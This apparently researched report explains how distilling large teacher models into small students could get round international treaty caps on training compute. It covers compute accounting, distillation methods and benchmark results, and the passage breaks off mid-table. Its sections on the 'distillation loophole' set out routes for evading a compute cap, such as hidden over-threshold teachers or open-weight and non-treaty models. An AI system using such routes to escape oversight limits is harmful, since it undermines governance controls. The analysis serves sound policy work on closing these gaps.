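# Distillation from large AI models as a way round treaty limits on training compute

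## What is distillation, and how could it get round a limit on training compute?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and therefore cheaper to run, which is an ordinary commercial reason to distil.

Several draft international agreements would set a compute cap, a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Distillation could get round such a cap because a student can pick up abilities that its teacher gained in a far larger training run, while its own run stays small. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether it counts the teacher's computation as well as the student's.

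### Models and how developers train them

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The function contains adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the model's predictions. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word.

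Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The model trains on a huge and varied body of text, often trillions of tokens, and picks up general knowledge. Post-training is all later training of the same model, for instance on examples of good answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that training on example answers added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, it estimated that post-training made up roughly 20% of the total. Distillation can take place in either stage.

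Inference means running the finished model to get answers from it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Other models stay on their developer's servers, and customers reach them through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's reply. The developer can see which account is asking and can cut it off, but nobody can do this once the parameters are public.

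### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips carry out in vast numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

- Training a model costs about 6 × parameters × tokens.
- Running a model costs about 2 × parameters × tokens.

Both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives them as follows. When a token passes through the model, in what is called the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This takes about four operations per weight, twice as many as the forward pass, because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about six operations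 per weight for each token.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes 2 × 10^10 × 10^3, or 2 × 10^13 FLOP. The model would have to generate three billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did.

The rules fit dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. The approximation is good enough for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The approximation is somewhat less reliable for very small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites evidence that leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into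 numbers, biases estimates for these models. Students are often small, but treaty limits differ by factors of ten, so errors of this size rarely matter.

Another way to calculate total training compute, which requires no knowledge of the model, is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that they achieved. That fraction is typically 20% to 60% for language models. In the data that Erben and colleagues examined, the results of the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

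### Why drafters choose compute

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind one draft agreement. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. Its governance team would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and by then any dangerous model already exists. A developer can, however, calculate the training FLOP before the run begins, using the planned number of parameters and tokens.

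Outsiders can also check training compute, because big training runs need many specialised chips for a long time. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long they ran, can work out the most compute the developer could have used there without seeing its code or data. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which its draft prohibits training. That figure matches 16-bit arithmetic at the chips' full theoretical speed. At the usual 20% to 60% of that speed, the run would take between three and ten years. MIRI concedes that a cluster as small as 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, so the check works best on large sites.

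The last reason, that compute roughly tracks capability, is the weakest, and distillation bears on it most. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Performance on any particular task follows compute much less closely, as Erben and colleagues point out. The relation also changes over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and expects newer data to show a faster fall. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research on better algorithms.

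A rough proxy is enough for many purposes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A treaty that forbids training above a threshold needs a more accurate proxy, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never get a closer look.

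### Where distillation breaks the link

Anyone who caps the compute of a single training run is assuming that the model's capability came from that run. This is close to true when the model trains on human-written text, because people used no FLOP to write it. A teacher model's output is different, because it carries over some of what an earlier and perhaps much larger computation produced. The formula for training compute has no term for the origin of the text, so the 10-billion-parameter run in the example above comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP whether its trillion tokens came from people or from a model that took a thousand times as much compute to train.

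Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. In their example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for the model DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that the developers had distilled to help produce V3.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how someone might exploit the gap on purpose. In one scenario, a company trains a teacher above the legal threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that distillation and related techniques can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. This estimate is rough because it depends largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model with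 a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens.

Their scenario concerns thresholds that trigger reporting and safety duties. Under a treaty that bans large training runs outright, training the hidden teacher would itself be a violation, and inspectors would be looking for that kind of run. It would be easier to use an existing model as the teacher. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep using models that predate it, including those above its limit, so a distiller could start from one of these without carrying out a forbidden run. A model from a country outside the treaty would also work.

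### What a rule might count

Three separate amounts of computation go into a distilled model, and "training compute" could plausibly mean the first, the first two or all three.

| Quantity | What it covers | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Student compute | Updating the student's own parameters | 6 × student parameters × training tokens |
| Teacher inference compute | Producing or scoring the student's training data | 2 × teacher parameters × tokens processed |
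| Teacher training compute | Training the teacher in the first place | 6 × teacher parameters × the teacher's own training tokens |

Researchers differ in which compute they count when they report on their own work. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts student compute, teacher inference compute and the compute for any text the student generates during training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on models trained entirely on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. Across the whole project, generating text took 10,804 hours of chip time and training took 4,936, so a count of training alone would have missed more than two thirds of the total. That total also excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the first training examples for the project's helper models. Those calls ran on Google's hardware,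 and an outside customer cannot directly measure their FLOP.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for strict limits on AI, goes furthest. It defines a model's training compute as every computation that could have affected the result, and this includes the training compute of any AI model that contributed, defined in the same way. Under this definition, a student's training compute includes all of its teacher's, as well as that of the teacher's own teacher if there was one.

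### What a treaty could do about it

Drafters can count the teacher model by adding some or all of its compute to the student's total, or by checking only whether the teacher itself exceeded the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos propose the second approach for existing laws, so that a student would carry the full legal duties whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, however small the student was. Their alternative is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Casper and colleagues also want to count the teacher, but they exempt resources that are openly available and free. In a treaty that bans large runs, a strict version of this rule would have the odd effect of forbidding anyone to distil from today's large models while people went on using them every day.

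A treaty could instead leave the way training compute is counted unchanged and restrict access to the teacher's outputs. It might require companies to check who their API customers are, limit how much text each customer may collect, or keep the parameters of powerful models off the internet. These measures work only for teachers that somebody still controls, so they would not prevent distillation from an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

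The treaty text can also leave out distillation. If it limits only the FLOP of the training run, only the compute used to train the student counts towards the limit. Drafters may leave distillation out because they never thought of it, or because they judge that an unenforceable rule is worse than none. The omission might be harmless, depending on what the treaty is for.

Any successful distillation is a problem if the fear is that existing capabilities will spread. It gives more people abilities that only a few developers had before, in a model that runs on modest hardware and may lack the original developer's safeguards. But a student model that only approaches its teacher's abilities does not add to the fear that someone will create a capability no model has yet had. MIRI similarly distinguishes its own aim, stopping anyone from training superintelligence, from the aim of holding AI at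 today's frontier, which might suit someone worried about jobs. A good copy of an old model seems tolerable under MIRI's aim.

The two worries are partly linked. MIRI observes that if the ability to do AI research became widespread, limits on that research would be harder to verify, so a copy of a research-capable model, made with little compute, would help people evade another part of the agreement. For distillation to produce new capability directly, a student would have to surpass its teacher while staying under the cap. If that student could then teach the next one, a developer could repeat the step without ever doing a training run that the cap forbids.

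## How does a student model learn from a teacher?

How a student learns depends on what the distiller can get from the teacher. Someone who has the teacher's weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, while an API customer usually gets only text. Researchers call these white-box and black-box distillation.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

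p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, shifting probability from the most likely token to the others without changing how the tokens rank.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and used the temperature to show what a trained model has learned about wrong answers. They point out that an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

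The same is true of text. Suppose that a vocabulary has only three tokens and that the teacher must continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". With invented logits, the softmax gives:

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Correct label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 95.2% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Sydney | 2 | 4.7% | 17.8% | 0% |
| banana | −2 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0% |

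The correct label marks Sydney and banana as equally wrong answers for the capital of Australia. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is the kind of thing that could be a capital, which may help the student with other questions.

The difference shows up in the training loss, which is usually cross-entropy, the negative sum over all tokens of the target probability times the logarithm of the student's probability. Suppose one student matches the teacher exactly and another swaps the teacher's probabilities for Sydney and banana. Measured against the correct label, both have a loss of 0.05, so this loss doesn't distinguish them. Measured against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2, the loss is 0.58 for the first student and 0.89 for the second. At temperature 1 the gap would be 0.19 instead of 0.31, because the tokens they disagree about have so little probability.

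Hinton and his co-authors combined both kinds of target in one loss:

Loss = w × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, both models at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the correct label, student at temperature 1)

The weight w sets the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the correct label, and they generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct label. The factor T² is there because the gradients from the teacher's probabilities shrink as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

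One of their experiments shows how much a student can learn from these small probabilities. They trained a student to read handwritten digits but removed every 3 from its training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected its learned bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

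For a language model, the distiller applies this loss at every position of the training text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means 100,000 teacher probabilities for each token of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to handle this much data. The distiller can run the teacher once, store its logits, often only the highest few at each position, and then train many students on them. Alternatively, the distiller can run the teacher alongside the student and compute the teacher's logits for each batch during training.

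White-box methods face an obstacle when the teacher and student use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that these methods need both models to share a vocabulary. If the teacher has a single token for "Canberra" while the student splits it into "Can" and "berra", the student's probability for "Can" also covers "Canada" and "Cannes", so it isn't directly comparable with the teacher's probability for "Canberra". Researchers are working on ways to translate between vocabularies, and *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) addresses the problem for models from different families.

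*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls white-box distillation impractical for closed models such as GPT-5, because outsiders typically cannot see their internal states. In practice, a distiller who wants the teacher's full probabilities uses an open-weight model or one of their own.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

A simpler method requires only the teacher's text. The distiller collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as in training on human writing. The teacher and student can use different tokenisers, because the student's own tokeniser can split any text.

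van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, derive this method from probability matching. The distiller no longer sees the teacher's distribution, only a token drawn from it. The target therefore becomes 100% for that token and 0% for all others, and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Many sampled completions together show the student the teacher's preferences, although each one gives only a single answer, like the correct label in the Canberra example. If the teacher completed that sentence 1,000 times, about 952 of the completions would be Canberra, 47 Sydney and one banana. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, states that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same training objective as training on the full distribution. An API customer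 can thus make up for missing logits by buying more text. In a long answer almost every context occurs only once, so the student sees one sample from each distribution and has to generalise across similar contexts.

With reasoning models, the distiller trains the student on the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text in which the teacher works towards its final answer. Such traces are often public. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, a dataset of reasoning prompts with responses from the open-weight model QwQ-32B. Because the dataset already included the responses, the lab did not have to run a teacher for this stage.

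Some APIs hide the trace or return only a summary. A student can still learn from the final answers, but it has to find the intermediate steps itself. Even a complete trace may not suit the student. Van Duijn and colleagues report that small students sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces.

Distillation has a further weakness, even if the distiller can see everything the teacher writes. During training, the student always continues text by the teacher. In use, it continues its own text, including its own mistakes, which it has not been trained to recover from. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result showing that, in learning by imitation, the total error from such mistakes grows in the worst case with the square of the length of the task.

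A student's errors can compound over a long answer. Suppose a student slips on one token in 10,000 and never recovers. On average, about 48 tokens would be off track in a 1,000-token answer and about 187 in a 2,000-token answer, nearly four times as many. If the student recovered immediately after each slip, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real students often recover, so the higher figures are upper limits, but reasoning traces can run to many thousands of tokens, which leaves more room for errors to build up.

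### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with this weakness by training the student on its own text. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, each round has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets a reward: the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
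4. An update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

In the Canberra example, a student might give Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and banana 10%. If it writes "Canberra", the reward is +0.46, because the teacher gave that token a higher probability than the student did. The reward is −1.85 for "Sydney" and −4.75 for "banana". Weighted by how often the student would write each token, the average reward is −0.75.

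Without the minus sign, that average is the reverse KL divergence between the two models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical, and it depends on which of the two comes first:

- Forward KL = Σ_i p_teacher(i) × log [p_teacher(i) / p_student(i)]
- Reverse KL = Σ_i p_student(i) × log [p_student(i) / p_teacher(i)]

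Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, so it is large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so it is large if the student often writes something the teacher almost never would. Probability matching usually minimises forward KL, because it minimises the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, which Song and Zheng show equals forward KL plus a constant. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text also minimises forward KL, but it uses samples of the teacher's writing instead of its probabilities.

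A student that copied its teacher perfectly would bring both to zero. A small student usually can't, and then the choice matters. Suppose that a teacher knows two equally good ways to start a proof and one bad way, and that the student can manage only one of two imperfect copies:

| | Good start A | Good start B | Bad start | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
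| Student that covers both | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that picks one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimising forward KL selects the student that covers both good starts, even though it begins badly 30% of the time, while minimising reverse KL selects the one that nearly always starts well but almost never uses start B. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued for reverse KL on the grounds that a small student should write what it can write correctly and leave out the teacher's rarer variants. This makes the student's output less varied. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on the less likely tokens.

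A distiller can choose the divergence separately from the source of the text. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained students on text the students had generated, using forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two, and found that the best choice depended on the task. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, distillers now mostly use forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. The paper also lists the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as having used on-policy distillation in post-training.

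One limit of this method is that a negative reward marks a token as wrong without identifying the right one. Song and Zheng explain that when an update makes one token less likely, most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely for the student. A token that the teacher favours but the student has almost never used gains very little. Distillers therefore usually fine-tune the student on example answers, often the teacher's, before starting on-policy training. They can also score more tokens than the one sampled. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that compare the two models over a handful of likely tokens or over the whole vocabulary, which corrects more at each position but requires more of the teacher's probabilities.

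The teacher's scores are also less reliable on text that the teacher would never have written. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and misses that they melt. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the text before it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues, in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, found that as student answers get longer, they drift further from the teacher's distribution and the teacher's guidance gets worse.

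Sources disagree about whether a student can exploit the scores. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. But Gu and colleagues found that some students, especially small ones, hacked the scores by writing degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave a high probability. Both observations can be right, because a bad answer can still be probable. For example, once a phrase has appeared five times, a sixth is likely. Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling.

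On-policy distillation needs unusual access to the teacher, because the distiller must be able to submit the student's text and get back the teacher's probability for each token. An API that reports probabilities only for text it generates is not enough. This is easy with an open-weight teacher, and distillers normally run the teacher themselves throughout training. For example, LMSYS (2026) describes a training framework called Miles that hosts the teacher next to the student and can combine the teacher's signal with rewards for completing the task.

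### The teacher as a judge

A distiller who can get only text from the teacher can still train the student on the student's own answers by asking the teacher to judge them. In the simplest form, the teacher ranks several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the student more likely to write the higher-ranked ones. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Zephyr, a small model trained on answers that strong models had written and ranked.

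The judgement can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes those that score well more likely. However, a single score per answer doesn't show which of several thousand tokens caused a failure, whereas on-policy distillation scores every token.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried to get more information from each judgement. For every prompt, they collected four answers from the teacher and eight from the student. The teacher compared the two sets and wrote four to twelve weighted criteria aimed at what the student's answers lacked. It then checked each student answer against each criterion, without seeing its own answers. Each student answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

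One example problem is to find a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such n exists, because the expression is always odd. One student answer contained a correct factorisation and coherent reasoning but lacked the general argument, and it scored 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another contained a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. It scored 5 points, or 0.23, all for stating a final answer. When a judge gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

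In maths tests with the same student and teacher, this text-only method worked better than on-policy training with logits. The paper suggests this is because the criteria were better at identifying correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to competition problems, the criteria favoured the correct one 90% of the time, while the teacher's token probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The tests used a single 4-billion-parameter student and problems with clear right answers, so the advantage may not carry over to other kinds of work. But they show that hiding logits does not rule out on-policy training.

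A distiller can even train a student without having the teacher judge the student's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the answers of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, from the student's. The student's reward was the discriminator's score, so it learned to give answers that were harder to tell apart from the teacher's. This method needs only the teacher's answers, and the discriminator runs on the distiller's own chips.

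A judge, by contrast, has to be available throughout training. One pass through the roughly 17,000 maths prompts that Hong and colleagues used would require about 68,000 teacher answers, 17,000 sets of criteria and checks on 136,000 student answers. If the teacher is accessed through an API, its developer handles all of those requests and could notice or refuse them.

### Access and compute compared

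The compute needed to train a student depends more on the stage of training than on the method. Probability matching during pre-training takes as much compute for the student as ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens. The other methods are mostly used in post-training and take far less. Thinking Machines Lab estimated 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP for fine-tuning its 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts, and 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP for the on-policy distillation that followed. The second figure is about one 12,000th of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, although neither figure includes the student's pre-training. When the student generates its own training text, this adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the 6 used for training.

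| Method | Access needed | Who runs the teacher | Typical student compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Logits or output probabilities, normally with a shared tokeniser; in practice usually the weights | The distiller, once if they store the scores | 6 × parameters × tokens; 6 × 10^22 FLOP for 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | Text only, preferably with reasoning traces | The API's operator or the distiller; nobody, if the text is already public | About 4 × 10^20 FLOP for 8 billion parameters and 400,000 prompts |
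| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, normally with a shared tokeniser; in practice usually the weights | The distiller, throughout training | About 8 × 10^19 FLOP for 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning |
| Teacher as judge | Text only | The API's operator or the distiller, throughout training | 6 × parameters × tokens, plus 2 × parameters × tokens for writing the answers |

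## How much capability can a student absorb, and for how much compute?

A student can acquire most of its teacher's skill at competition mathematics and programming with very little added compute, sometimes less than a thousandth of what its own pre-training used. This works only if the student is already a well pre-trained model. Distillation saves much less compute when the student learns from a teacher from the start of pre-training, and none if somebody has to train the teacher just for that purpose. Facts and long tasks transfer less well than short problems with checkable answers.

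### Distilling from the start of pre-training

For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple ran what was, to their knowledge, the largest controlled study of distillation. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some experiments varied the student's size and the amount of text while keeping the teacher fixed, and others varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then measured each student's loss on human-written text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

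They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher with long training is as useful as a large one with short training if both predict text equally well. Their law for the student's loss is:

Student loss = L_T + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the bracket are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, so a big enough student with enough text ends up at its teacher's loss. M is a multiplier that depends on how good the teacher is:

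M = (1 / L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f)]^(−c × f)

L_0 is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c, d and f are further fitted constants. The law therefore behaves differently depending on whether the teacher is much better than the student would have been without distillation. It matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

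For the same student compute, distillation beats ordinary training when that compute is modest. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always overtakes distillation, because it can find the best solution available to a model of that size, while a distilled student usually inherits some of its teacher's limits. Larger students need more compute before ordinary training overtakes. In this study, distillation brought a model close to its best possible performance sooner but did not improve that best. Distillation is still useful under a compute cap, because the cap keeps training compute modest.

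A budget-dependent crossover might also explain why earlier results conflict. Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation in pre-training improved Google's Gemma models but made another team's models worse. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, cites the small language model DistilBERT as an early success. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute.

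Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on how much of the teacher's computation one counts. Busbridge and colleagues compared four ways of counting. The FLOP figures below apply them to an invented case, a student with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens and a teacher with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion:

| What counts | Total in the example | Distillation against ordinary training at equal total compute |
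|---|---|---|
| Student compute only | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Better up to a crossover |
| Student compute and teacher inference compute | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Better up to a crossover |
| Student compute and teacher training compute, with stored logits | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Always worse |
| All three | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Always worse |

When the teacher's training is counted, a developer who wants a single model of a given size does better to train it directly. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since otherwise training a second model first would beat training on the data itself. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A cap that counts only student compute always leaves out the teacher's training, which is the case where distillation looks best.

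The study measured only how well models predict text, and its models were small by current standards. The paper also gives the law's predictions for budgets of 10^25 FLOP, but these extrapolate far beyond the runs the law is based on.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher lowers the formula's first term, L_T, but is harder to copy, which raises M. Suppose an improvement cuts the teacher's loss from 2.4 to 2.2, while the distance between teacher and student grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The student's loss rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher grew with the teacher's ability in every case they examined. For small students, the divergence eventually outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

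*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) sought a rule for the best teacher size for any student size, by pruning teachers of various sizes down to smaller students and distilling each teacher into its student. Busbridge and colleagues consider size a special case. In their account, the capacity gap is a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on their training as well as their parameter counts. The best teacher for a given student is therefore one with the right loss, and larger students can use better teachers.

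*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* shows something similar in post-training. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It gained nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same DeepSeek family. The researchers then switched to a teacher that was a copy of the student with further reinforcement learning. This teacher scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, yet the student closed more than 80% of its gap to the new teacher.

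The researchers think this happened because the 7-billion model had learned from the same data as the student and so had little new to teach it, despite its higher scores. To test this, they used the 7-billion model to teach the copy that had received extra reinforcement learning. Although the teacher scored slightly higher than the copy, the copy fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. The same thing happened when the copy was taught by its own earlier version.

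A second condition for success was that teacher and student reason in similar ways, which the researchers measured by how often the two models' most likely next tokens matched. A distiller can bring the models closer by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers. A student fine-tuned on 200,000 answers before on-policy training did clearly better than one that was not. The capacity gap therefore limits a distiller's choice of teacher and requires some extra preparation, but it does not prevent distillation under a cap.

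### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to distillation for teaching a small model to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on these students. It then compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student with a Qwen model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

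On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the distilled model answered 72.6% of questions correctly and the other model 47.0%. R1 scored 79.8%. The distilled model also led by 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 57.2% to 40.2% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. Copying a large model that had already learned to reason thus worked much better than having the small model learn to reason by itself. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

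The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison of costs. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on teacher text. They continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | |
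| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on every test with a tenth of the chip time. Even if its 1,800 hours of chip time had all been on H100 chips at full theoretical speed, it would have used about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft.

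The Qwen team also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The team took this as a sign that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. But each year's contest has only 30 questions, so each increase is one extra problem.

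Thinking Machines Lab followed the Qwen recipe with an 8-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. That second stage used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, half of it for the teacher. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the student. By that estimate, fine-tuning alone would take 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the teacher's text already existed, and about 30 times as much if someone had to generate it.

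Both ratios are uncertain because the lab extrapolated to 2 million prompts from the shorter run. The lab also calculated the teacher's FLOP for Qwen3-32B but used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student and comes from the same family, so the result shows how little compute a base model needs to recover the post-training of its own finished version. It is weaker evidence about distilling a much larger model into a small one.

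In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on far less data, just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The same number of chips would need 730 days to reach MIRI's limit. The student scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. In the Qwen team's tests, the same chat model scored 18.8% without this training.

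Developers have since made distillation routine. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of frontier models, reports that the labs all say they use it because the teacher gives feedback on every token.

### What students fail to pick up

Mathematics scores give a flattering picture of distillation. The Qwen team tested R1, its 32-billion-parameter student and the ordinary chat version of a Qwen model of the same size and generation on a wider range of tasks. Their results make it possible to estimate how much of the distance to the teacher the student covered:

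| Test | Qwen2.5-32B chat model | Student of R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 88% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 54.5 | 64.3 | 74% |
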